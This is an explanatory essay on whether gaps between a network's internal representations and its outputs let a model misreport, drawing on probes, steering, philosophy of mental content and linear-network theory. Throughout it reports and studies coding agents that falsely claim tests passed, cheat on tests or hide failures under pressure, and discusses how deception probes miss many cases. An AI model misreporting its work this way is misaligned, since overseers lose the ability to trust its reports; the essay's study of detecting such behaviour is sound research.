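# The gap between internal representations and behaviour in neural networks, and whether it lets a model misreport

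## What is the gap between a network's internal representations and its behaviour?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on many examples. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and produce more text. Between input and output, they compute long lists of intermediate numbers. Some patterns in these numbers carry information, such as whether a noun is plural, what a file contains, or what task the user has set. A pattern of this kind is an internal representation if the network uses it to produce its output. Some outputs are reports, which state how something is. A report can differ from what the network represents, which can itself be wrong about the world.

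A coding agent is a language model that edits software and runs commands on its own. Suppose one changes a program, runs the tests, and tells its user that they passed when they failed. The agent may have registered the test log as a pass, or it may have registered a failure and written "passed" anyway, and the user cannot tell which from the false report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, found that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions.

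Following the vision scientist David Marr, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a cash register to explain the difference between what a system does and how it does it. The register's behaviour is to add numbers. To do this, it needs a format for numbers (decimal, binary, even Roman numerals), a procedure that suits the format, and gears or silicon to carry the procedure out. The printed total does not show which format the machine used. For deception, He and colleagues ask how a model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce the output.

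### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes on a particular input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

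The vectors travel through the layers in what researchers call the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to an information highway from which each layer reads and to which each layer writes. The arithmetic is simple, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, set it out:

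stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions in the text. For example, it can carry the line "3 failed" from the test log to the place where the agent is writing its summary. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its result to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and selects a token. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the computation.

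### Reading activations with probes

People can't interpret a vector of several thousand numbers by looking at it, so researchers train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to extract information from it. To build a probe for the coding agent, they would run the model on many test logs, some with failures and some without, and save the activations *h* at a chosen layer. They would then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for failures and low for passes. If the probe also works on new logs, the activations contain information about the test result.

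Barez and colleagues list several ways to read too much into such a finding. A powerful probe can work out the property itself from other information, or fit noise. One check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. An accuracy of 95% on the real labels is much stronger evidence about the network if the probe reaches only 52% on the random ones than if it reaches 90%. A probe can also read information that later layers never use. A probe's failure is inconclusive too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while they remain encrypted. Such a system uses its information at every step, but a simple probe would find none of it.

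Researchers usually measure a detector's quality by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for false reports gives three false reports the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a false report with a correct one, and the false report scores higher in all of them except the pair 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

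A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. In the small example, a user who will accept no false alarms must set the alarm threshold above 0.6, and then misses one false report in three. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts from a different model, Google's Gemini. The result is therefore evidence that GLM's activations distinguish falsified runs from others, but it is no evidence of what Gemini represented while it wrote them.

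### Testing causes with steering

To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change the activations and watch what happens to the output. In steering they add a chosen vector *v* to the stream:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push. A common way to compute *v* is to average the activations over one kind of input and subtract the average over another, for instance failing logs minus passing logs. Barez and colleagues describe a direction computed this way from requests that a model refuses and matched requests that it complies with. Moving the activations along this direction strongly changes how readily the model refuses. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that hide failed tasks from their users, pushing their activations towards honest reports.

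In a related test, researchers remove information by subtracting from *h* its component along the probe's direction, then check what the model can no longer do. If performance drops, either the information mattered or the subtraction damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Steering is also limited, because a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another, and adding one vector can change several things at once. Steering gives evidence that a direction influences behaviour but doesn't explain how the behaviour comes about.

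### When a pattern counts as a representation

Together the two techniques give a working definition of representation, which Lampinen and colleagues take from neuroscience. A pattern of activity represents a piece of information if one can reliably decode it from the pattern and changing the pattern changes behaviour as one would expect from that information.

Decoding alone is too weak a test of representation because almost everything in a network correlates with something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A walker who navigates by the map uses the information about the streets but not the information about the ink, so for her the map represents only the streets. Someone who can use the map only to soak up spilled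 milk uses none of its information.

The words "in the way that the information would lead one to expect" also matter, because any large disturbance of the activations will change the output somehow. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes two ways to test for the expected change. When researchers edited the pattern that seemed to encode the board in Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the board game Othello, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. For grammar, one can change the apparent encoding of "these" from plural to singular and check whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples" as a later word.

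If the coding agent represents a failure internally but writes "passed", pushing the pattern towards "pass" won't change that sentence. The experimenter has to look at other behaviour that should depend on the test result, such as whether the agent goes back to repair the failing function, or how it answers a later question when it is under no pressure. A pattern that controls that behaviour meets the second test even though the report to the user contradicts it.

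*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting, though philosophers disagree about what makes a pattern wrong rather than just different.

### Three gaps behind one false sentence

With these tools one can separate the ways in which the agent's "passed" might arise.

A network may misrepresent the world, meaning that its internal representation doesn't match the facts. Suppose a test log lists three failures but ends with the line "41 passed", and an agent reading it comes to encode in its activations that the tests passed. If the agent then reports a pass, its report accurately reflects its internal state. The error occurred earlier, when the network processed the log.

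The gap may also lie between the representation and the report. For example, an agent's activations encode a test failure, a probe can read it there, and the agent's next command opens the function that failed, but the agent still writes "passed" in its message to the user. If the false message serves some end, such as avoiding a penalty for missing a deadline, this is strategic misreporting. But the message may also come from something like habit, because summaries of finished work often include the statement that all tests pass, and the model may have been trained on many of them.

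There can also be a gap between the process that produced an output and the model's account of that process. Suppose the user discovers the failures and asks what happened. The agent says it misread the log, when its activations had encoded the failure all along and an instruction to finish by six o'clock led it to write the false report. The account can be wrong even when the original report was right. For example, an agent may correctly state that the tests passed but claim that it read the log, when itguessed the result from an earlier message. A wrong account is not necessarily dishonest, because the network may contain no representation of its own process from which it could have answered correctly.

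Behaviour alone can give some evidence about which gap is at work. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to separate deception from plain error by giving agents the relevant facts outright, such as an explicit error message when a tool fails. Each task has a neutral version and a version with the same facts but added pressure, a reward, lax checking or a conflict of goals. On the coding tasks, where the count includes cheating on the tests as well as making false claims about them, the deception rates of nine models ranged from 1.6% to 22.2% in the neutral versions and from 10.65% to 68.1% in the others. OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol went from 1.6% to 31.7%. Simple misreading should be about equally common in both versions, so the increase is evidence against misrepresentation as the whole explanation, though it doesn't rule it out. Xu and colleagues compared the agents' conduct with the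 information they had received but did not examine activations, and pressure might conceivably change how a model registers a log as well as what it writes.

A model's activations produce every token it outputs, including false ones, so a report that contradicts one internal state is still caused by the network's internal states as a whole. The residual stream shows how this can happen. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the final score of "passed" minus the score of "failed" is the sum of contributions from all the components that wrote to the stream. If the components carrying the test result contribute −2, and those responding to the deadline and to the usual wording of summaries contribute +3, the total is +1, which makes "passed" about 2.7 times as likely as "failed". The information about the failure was used in the computation but was outweighed. The gap is therefore between the content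 of an internal state, which carries the information that the tests failed, and the content of the report, which states that they passed.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a model's answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model believes. By belief they mean what the model takes to be most probable, which they also define formally.

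They illustrate this with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. One day the linesmen wrongly signal offside and he repeats their call. He is honest but wrong. Another referee is convinced that his linesmen take bribes, and overrules a call that was correct. He is also honest but wrong, though he was given the right information and rejected it because of what he believed about the linesmen. A coding agent can likewise err because it receives a corrupted log or because it misreads a good one.

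The four possible combinations look like this when the tests have in fact failed:

| What the agent represents | What it reports | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| failed | "failed" | yes | yes |
| passed | "passed" | no | yes |
| failed | "passed" | no | no |
| passed | "failed" | yes | no |

In the last row, an agent that wrongly registers a pass but reports a failure, perhaps to obtain more computing time, tells the truth by accident.

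Checking truthfulness requires only the facts, but checking honesty also requires some way to establish what the model takes to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no such method. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) infer a model's beliefs from its answers, without examining its internals. They first ask the model about a fact in a situation that rewards a false answer. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a mismatch between statement and belief as a lie, and a mismatch between belief and fact as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

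The method assumes that a model's answers to neutral questions match what it represents internally, and a gap between representation and report would undermine that assumption. If a coding agent internally represented the failure but wrote "passed" under pressure, then repeated "passed" in answer to a neutral question, the method would classify it as honest but inaccurate.

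## How can a representation be wrong about what it tracks?

Calling an agent honest but inaccurate assumes that its internal state can be wrong. In the earlier example, the agent reads a test log that lists three failures but ends with "41 passed", and its activations enter the state that normally goes with a pass. An engineer would say that the agent misread the log. But the network did its arithmetic correctly, and the state is only a pattern of numbers, which could equally be called a correct representation of "a log that ends by counting passes". Philosophers met the same difficulty in the 1980s, when they tried to say in purely physical terms what a brain state is about.

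### Information and the disjunction problem

A natural first answer is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire, and perhaps some brain states are about horses in the same way. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the relation exactly. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

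where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. Dretske insists on 1 because lower thresholds misbehave. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is large (0.91) but not the information that it is red and large, since the probability of both together might be below 0.9. So that the requirement isn't impossible to meet, he holds some background conditions fixed, for example that the gauge's spring hasn't snapped.

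On this definition no signal can carry false information. Dretske accepts that, and compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so a belief can't get its content from information alone.

Requiring only that a state correlate well with what it represents, rather than indicate it with certainty, still doesn't explain how the state can be wrong. Suppose a certain state in a woman's brain occurs when she sees a horse, and one night it also occurs when she sees a cow. For this to be a mistake, as it seems to be, the state must represent only horses. But the state correlates better with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse", because the longer description also covers the cow she saw. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, hers represents "horse or cow at night", and she made no mistake. Any other mistake she might make would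 likewise become part of what the state represents, and so would stop being a mistake. *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (Fodor, 1984) makes this argument, and philosophers call the difficulty the disjunction problem, after the logical term for "or".

Thoughts about things that don't exist pose a further problem. Fodor points out that a picture can resemble a unicorn, but that something merely possible can't cause anything. No unicorn has ever caused a thought, so thoughts about unicorns carry no information about unicorns, and it is unclear what makes them about unicorns.

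Dretske explains error through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds to birds. That structure now means "bird", because it developed to carry that information. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure still means "bird", so the child has a false belief. Fodor replies that the child would also have said "bird" if an airplane had passed during the lessons, so the lessons established a response to birds or airplanes. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor thinks this answer abandons the project, because it makes the content depend on the teacher's intentions, and intentions are among the things the theory is supposed to explain.

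The answer seems to work better for a neural network, because training corrects it by a formula. The procedure measures how far each output is from the target and adjusts the weights accordingly, which determines whether a cow seen at night and labelled "cow" would have weakened the network's "horse" response. But people supply the labels, and if they had mistaken cows seen at night for horses, training would have strengthened that response.

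### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, says that a theory of representation has to explain both how something can be a representation without being true and how something can fail to be a representation at all. If representing just means standing in some relation to a fact, the theory can't distinguish a false belief from a stone, because both lack that relation.

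A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A stopped heart is failing to pump blood, which is still its function, whereas a stone has no function to fail at. According to teleosemantics, a mental state represents what it has the function of tracking, and misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction. The function comes from history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most defenders hold that an organ's function is the effect for which selection favoured organs of that type. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function, because thumping didn't help our ancestors survive. Several defenders also count individual learning as a source of functions.

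Fodor's essay shows why a representation seems to need a function before it can be wrong. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with both his body temperature and the air temperature, and there is no reason to say that it represents one and is distorted by the other. The height of a thermometer's column also depends on several things, including the vacuum in the tube. But a thermometer is for measuring air temperature, so a faulty vacuum makes the reading wrong. In 1984 Fodor was willing to rely on natural functions of this kind, though he later rejected the idea.

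In Millikan's version, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors survive when there was danger, so a splash means danger here and now, and a splash without danger is false. The signal doesn't have to meet Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1. Most splashes could be false alarms, provided that enough were true for the habit of diving to improve survival overall.

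A representation can malfunction even when no part is broken, as a healthy eye can in the dark. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* notes that devices sometimes operate under conditions that aren't normal for performing their functions. If the woman at the window has a horse state because it helped people find and handle horses, then the presence of horses explained its successes, and the state means "horse". When the cow sets it off that night, the state fails to do its job, though nothing is wrong with her brain.

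Philosophers can still disagree about what the job is. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. For Millikan, the frog's visual state means "food", because only food benefited its ancestors. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, holds that it means "something small, dark and moving", because a frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for responding to it. If a frog swallows a lead pellet, its visual state is therefore wrong according to Millikan but right according to Neander. Neander's theory covers only sensory states, but if one applies her rule to the horse state, it may mean "horse-shaped outline". The state would then be right about the cow, which has such an outline in the dark. So teleosemantics explains how error is possible but doesn't settle whether this case is an error.

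Fodor later raised a related objection, which *Darwin and Disjunction* reports and answers. If two descriptions fit exactly the same things, then selection for tracking one is also selection for tracking the other. Suppose our ancestors never met a cow at night. Every horse they met was also a "horse or cow at night", so their history would seem to favour neither description. The paper replies that a state counts as the solution to a problem only under some descriptions. This seems right to me as far as explanation goes, because the fact that the animal was a horse explains why someone could ride it, and "or cow at night" adds nothing to that explanation.

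### Error as bad prediction

A comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, proposes a test that doesn't depend on the state's history. Under this test, the horse state is mistaken if it leads the observer to make bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight will show. If she confidently expects a horse and the flashlight shows a cow, she was wrong. If she expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, her state may mean "horse or cow at night", in which case she has made no mistake.

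Suppose a language model is continuing a story that reads "She switched on the flashlight and saw a", and the horse state leads it to give "horse" a probability of 0.95 and "cow" 0.02. The usual measure of how bad a prediction is takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "cow", the confident model scores 3.91, while a model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. But if only one such animal in fifty turns out to be a cow, the confident model does better on average, scoring 0.13 against 0.69. The proposal therefore needs to specify whether a bad prediction is one that turns out wrong in the particular case or one that comes from a poor policy.

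The two accounts also differ on the role of history. Another commenter on the dialogue objects that firing at cows at night may never have been selected against, so past selection gives no reason to call it a malfunction. Millikan can answer that no penalty is necessary, because content depends on what explained the past successes. The commenter would rather judge malfunction by later correction. If a friend points out the horns and the state stops firing at cows at night, then it was malfunctioning before.

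Philosophers test the role of history with Swampman, an imaginary exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* sets out the objection that, on the selectionist view, his states are about nothing, however normally he behaves, because he has no ancestors or learning history. On the prediction account, his states can still be wrong without that history, so if he stood at the window he would be as mistaken about the cow as anyone else.

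Explaining error through prediction is incomplete, because a prediction is also about something. If a brain state is wrong because it leads the brain to expect a horse, we still have to explain what makes that expectation about a horse. Mark Bickhard's theory, as Bielecka and Miłkowski describe it in *Representationalism and Rationality*, ties error to action instead, so an agent can detect an error when an action doesn't turn out as anticipated. Explaining what a prediction is about is less of a problem for a language model, because it predicts probabilities for particular words, which anyone can compare with the words that follow.

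Some errors might never make a prediction fail. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) considers the possibility that objects have no colours, in which case our experiences of colour would be wrong in the same way every time. She uses this case against Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, but it also raises a difficulty for the prediction account, since people who expect ripe tomatoes to look red would still be right.

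### Features that seem to mean several things

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often look for a feature, such as a direction in the activations, that is active exactly when some property is present. Many features turn out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Wentworth and Petersen suggest that in some of these cases the feature has one meaning and the network is sometimes wrong. In their example, an image generator receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, activates its horse vector, and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse.

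Suppose a researcher tests such a vector on 1,000 pictures, including 100 of horses and 20 of cows at night, and it is active on exactly those 120. The label "horse" is correct for 83% of the activations, and "horse or cow at night" is correct for all of them. A researcher who always picks the label that fits best will choose the second, which counts none of the activations as errors. The same would happen with any other network, so this method can never show that a network is wrong. Testing more pictures won't help, because this is Fodor's disjunction problem, which doesn't depend on sample size.

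Errors in a representation also make probes harder to interpret. Researchers usually label a probe's training examples by the facts, such as whether the tests really failed. If the agent misreads 5% of its logs, a probe that perfectly detected the agent's own verdict would score only 95% against those labels. A probe that scored 100% would have to be detecting something else, perhaps the line "3 failed", which may still be recoverable from the activations even though the agent didn't use it.

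Petersen offers teleosemantics as the standard remedy. In Wentworth's translation, finding out what a vector represents requires looking at what training optimised it to do as well as what it does now. Wentworth doesn't claim that this theory is right, only that it addresses an issue that correlations don't. Steering can provide some of the missing evidence. If the vector makes later layers draw a mane on the night cow, they are processing it as a horse, which is evidence for an error. If they preserve both possibilities, the disjunctive label looks better.

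An odd activation may also result from the researcher's error. One comment on the dialogue gives the example of a cat feature that responds to raccoons. The feature was found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The network's cat detector may itself respond to raccoons, or the tool may have identified the feature slightly inaccurately. Later layers might also correct the detector's mistakes, in which case the detector is wrong about raccoons but the network as a whole isn't.

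### What training selects for in a language model

To apply teleosemantics to a language model, one first has to decide whether training is a kind of selection. Nothing reproduces or dies. The procedure changes each weight *w* by a small step

Δ*w* = −η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how bad the output was, and η sets the size of the step. Weights thus move in whatever direction reduces the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Justin Garson on which selection needs only that some things persist over others because of their effects, without any copying, and training plausibly meets that standard.

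It is less clear whether training gives each internal state a function, because the loss depends on the output of the whole network. According to a further comment on the dialogue, a network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to something like "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training can therefore adjust every weight without giving every component a tidy meaning.

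Developers first train a language model to predict text. A state that responds to horses survives this training because it improves those predictions. It is hard to say whether such a state represents horses or passages about horses. Dretske found the same ambiguity in certain ocean bacteria, whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet can draw them up into water with oxygen, which kills them. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but they are working perfectly if it is to indicate the local magnetic field.

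Text is to the model roughly what the magnetic field is to the bacteria. But bacteria follow the field only to reach the sediment, which benefits them, whereas in text prediction the loss depends on the words themselves, and tracking the world is a means of predicting them. A model that continues a flat-earther's post with "the earth is flat" has done what training selected it to do, and Petersen remarks that by its own standards it isn't misrepresenting anything. The same conclusion follows from the prediction account, because the next words match what the model predicted.

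Later, developers train the model on rewards, which can change what its states are for. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward only if its program passes tests that the developers run themselves. A state that registers failure then helps earn the reward by sending the agent back to repair the code, which works only if something really failed. Judged by this new function, the agent's "passed" state is wrong in the case of the log that ends with "41 passed". If people who post such logs online usually go on to announce success, the state was still a good guide to the text that would follow.

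Functions do shift in this way. Penguins' ancestors had forelimbs for flying, and some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function, so that a flipper's function is swimming. But reward training may leave many of the older states unchanged, and it is then debatable whether they have taken on new functions or kept the old ones. The answer also depends on the reward. A reward from a person who reads the agent's summary favours states that track what that person will accept. Two networks could even reach identical weights through different kinds of training. On a strict teleosemantic view, their states might then differ in content, although every probe and steering experiment would give the same results on both.

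### Errors and false reports

A system can misrepresent something without having a motive to do so. Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits for a bus that was cancelled the day before. Her false belief explains why she waits and why waiting is sensible, but she gains nothing from being wrong. Similarly, a coding agent that misreads a log and takes a failed test to have passed will leave the broken function alone, start the next task, and report a pass, all because of the same mistake.

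*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) lists mere error among the ways of making a false statement without lying, since deception in the usual sense requires an intention to create a false belief. Strategic misreporting, by contrast, can start from an entirely correct representation. For example, an agent that has registered a failure may use that information to work out what to say to keep the user from looking at the logs.

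According to teleosemantics, when the agent misreads the log, one of its states has not done what training selected it to do. But if training rewarded summaries that pleased the reader, the agent can correctly register a failure in the log and still write "passed" without any malfunction.

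## Does a network's behaviour fix its internal representations?

Two coding agents that give the same reply to every test log they are shown may still represent test results differently, just as a cash register prints the same total whatever number format it uses inside. What researchers learn about the internals of one agent may therefore not hold for the other. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out exactly how much the internal representations of one very simple kind of network can vary while its behaviour stays the same.

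Their network has two layers of weights, the matrices W₁ and W₂, with nothing else between them:

*h* = W₁*x*, *y* = W₂*h* = W₂W₁*x*

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output and *h* the hidden layer, the network's only internal representation. A single matrix could do the same job, so the network has no practical use, but it is useful to study because training can shape its hidden layer in many ways and its mathematics is simple enough to solve completely.

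### Same outputs, different hidden layer

Let Q be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, Q⁻¹, exactly undoes its effect. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁*x*. This equals W₂W₁*x*, so the output is unchanged for every input, but the hidden layer changes from *h* to Q*h*.

For example, let W₁ and W₂ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Let Q have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so Q⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

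| Input | Hidden layer before | Hidden layer after | Output before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the change, the two hidden vectors have a dot product of 0, so they are at right angles. Afterwards, their dot product is 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 3/√10, or about 0.95, so they are only about 18 degrees apart. Both networks return their input exactly, but someone who compared their hidden layers might conclude that the first keeps the two inputs apart and the second represents them as nearly the same.

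The change also breaks probes built for the original network. Suppose that network represents a failed test as (1, 0) and a passed one as (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so an alarm threshold of 0.5 separates them. On the changed network, the same probe gives 2 and 1, so it raises the alarm for both. The information is still in the changed network, because a new probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 and 0 again.

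Braun and colleagues saw this on a larger scale when they let a network's weights drift at random among settings that solve the same task equally well. A linear decoder they had fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon performed badly, although the network still did its task. They note that neuroscientists find similar drift in animals, whose brain responses to a stimulus can change over time while their behaviour stays stable.

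### Four classes of solution

Q doesn't account for all the freedom. The first layer can also treat differences between inputs in many ways if they are irrelevant to the task or never occur in the training data. Braun and colleagues therefore describe every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible training error. Within this set they pick out three smaller classes, each of which also minimises a further quantity. In the table, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and X is the matrix of all training inputs.

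| Class | What the weights minimise besides training error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost any |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of the overall map | almost any |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², hidden activity plus readout weights | fixed up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², all the weights | fixed up to rotation and reflection |

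Geometry here means the table of dot products between the hidden vectors of every pair of inputs. A representation is task-specific if the training data fully determine that table, and task-agnostic if the table depends on which weights the network happens to have. Rotating or reflecting all the hidden vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so individual activations can look arbitrary even in a task-specific network. In the worked example, the original network belongs to both minimum-norm classes, and every other network in those classes also has the two hidden vectors at right angles. The version changed by Q is still a least-squares solution, but it belongs to neither minimum-norm class.

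"Almost any" is close to literal. One of their tasks is to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories such as alive, plant and vegetable. They found a general linear solution in which the hidden activations for the 16 items form a picture of an elephant, and the network still reaches the lowest possible error. The dot products between items then have a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy. In minimum representation-norm solutions, items that are closer in the hierarchy have more similar hidden vectors. Minimum weight-norm solutions mix the hierarchy with similarities among the input vectors, so even the two task-specific classes can differ.

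### What noise can and cannot settle

If so many hidden layers do the same job, one might expect some practical advantage to favour the sensible ones. Braun and colleagues tested three candidates, and only robustness to errors in the weights does so. Such errors might come from rounding when someone stores a model's weights with fewer digits. With suitably scaled random errors in both layers, the expected loss on *P* training examples is

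constant + (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²) / 2*P*

Minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum in brackets, so no other solutions are as robust to this noise. The geometry of these minimum-norm solutions is task-specific.

In the example, the squared norm of the readout weights rises from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7, and the hidden activity ‖W₁X‖² also rises from 2 to 7. Small random errors in the weights therefore increase the expected loss (half the mean squared error) 3.5 times as much. If each weight receives an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss is about 0.020 in the original network and 0.070 in the changed one. The changed network is more sensitive because (2, 1) and (1, 1) overlap heavily, so the second layer has to subtract one hidden unit from another to tell them apart, which magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in the second hidden unit shifts the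 original network's output by (0, 0.1) and the changed network's output by (−0.1, 0.2).

Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because it passes through both layers and Q cancels out. Input noise of variance σ² raises the expected loss by σ²‖W₂W₁‖²/2, which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Robustness to noisy inputs therefore favours least-squares solutions, which allow almost any hidden geometry.

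Low error on new data doesn't constrain the geometry either, for much the same reason. Test error depends on the outputs, which depend on the product W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers yield the same product. A network could score perfectly on unseen examples and stay accurate on corrupted versions of them, and we could still infer nothing from this about how its hidden layer arranges them.

### From linear networks to language models

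Most networks apply a non-linear function between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. If Q mixes the hidden units before this step, it changes which numbers are negative, so Q⁻¹ can no longer undo the mixing afterwards.

Some changes to a ReLU network's weights leave its outputs on the data exactly the same. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add units with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, or alter the weights for input directions absent from the data. Braun and colleagues made these four changes to networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU units that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits.

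The results resembled the linear case. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered weights for unused input directions, since noise makes the inputs vary in those directions. Weight noise hurt the other three kinds of altered network more than it hurt the original networks. The added units, for example, were harmless only while their outgoing weights were exactly zero. Duplicated units did less harm, because errors in the two copies partly averaged out.

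In a further experiment, they adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. This equivalence is weaker than in the linear case, because the probabilities behind each answer could change, and so could the answers on other images.

Transformers contain a true counterpart of Q. Each attention head multiplies the vectors it reads by a value matrix and later multiplies the result by an output matrix. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that applying any invertible matrix to the value matrix and its inverse to the output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a similar freedom in the matrices that determine which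 positions a head attends to, though some methods of encoding word order restrict it. These changes cancel before the head writes to the residual stream, so they wouldn't disturb a probe that reads the stream.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, answer the question more directly for the vectors at the very end of the stream. If two models assign the same probability to every next token after every text, and their final vectors span the whole space, those vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map, something like Q. But Nielsen and colleagues prove that when the probabilities are only nearly the same, there may be no linear map between the final vectors, however small the difference by a standard measure called KL divergence. They also found image classifiers that perform similarly well but have substantially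 different representations. The paper defines a stricter measure of closeness that does guarantee similar final vectors, but comparing two models' answers on a benchmark is a much looser test than either measure.

Less is known about the middle layers, where researchers often look for signs of dishonesty. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to any layer of a next-token predictor, but the result requires that the later layers neither squeeze nor stretch small distances too much, which is hard to check in practice. We therefore can't yet use the four classes of solution to determine how a particular language model's representations could vary without changing its behaviour. Still, models that perform equally well can have different internal representations.

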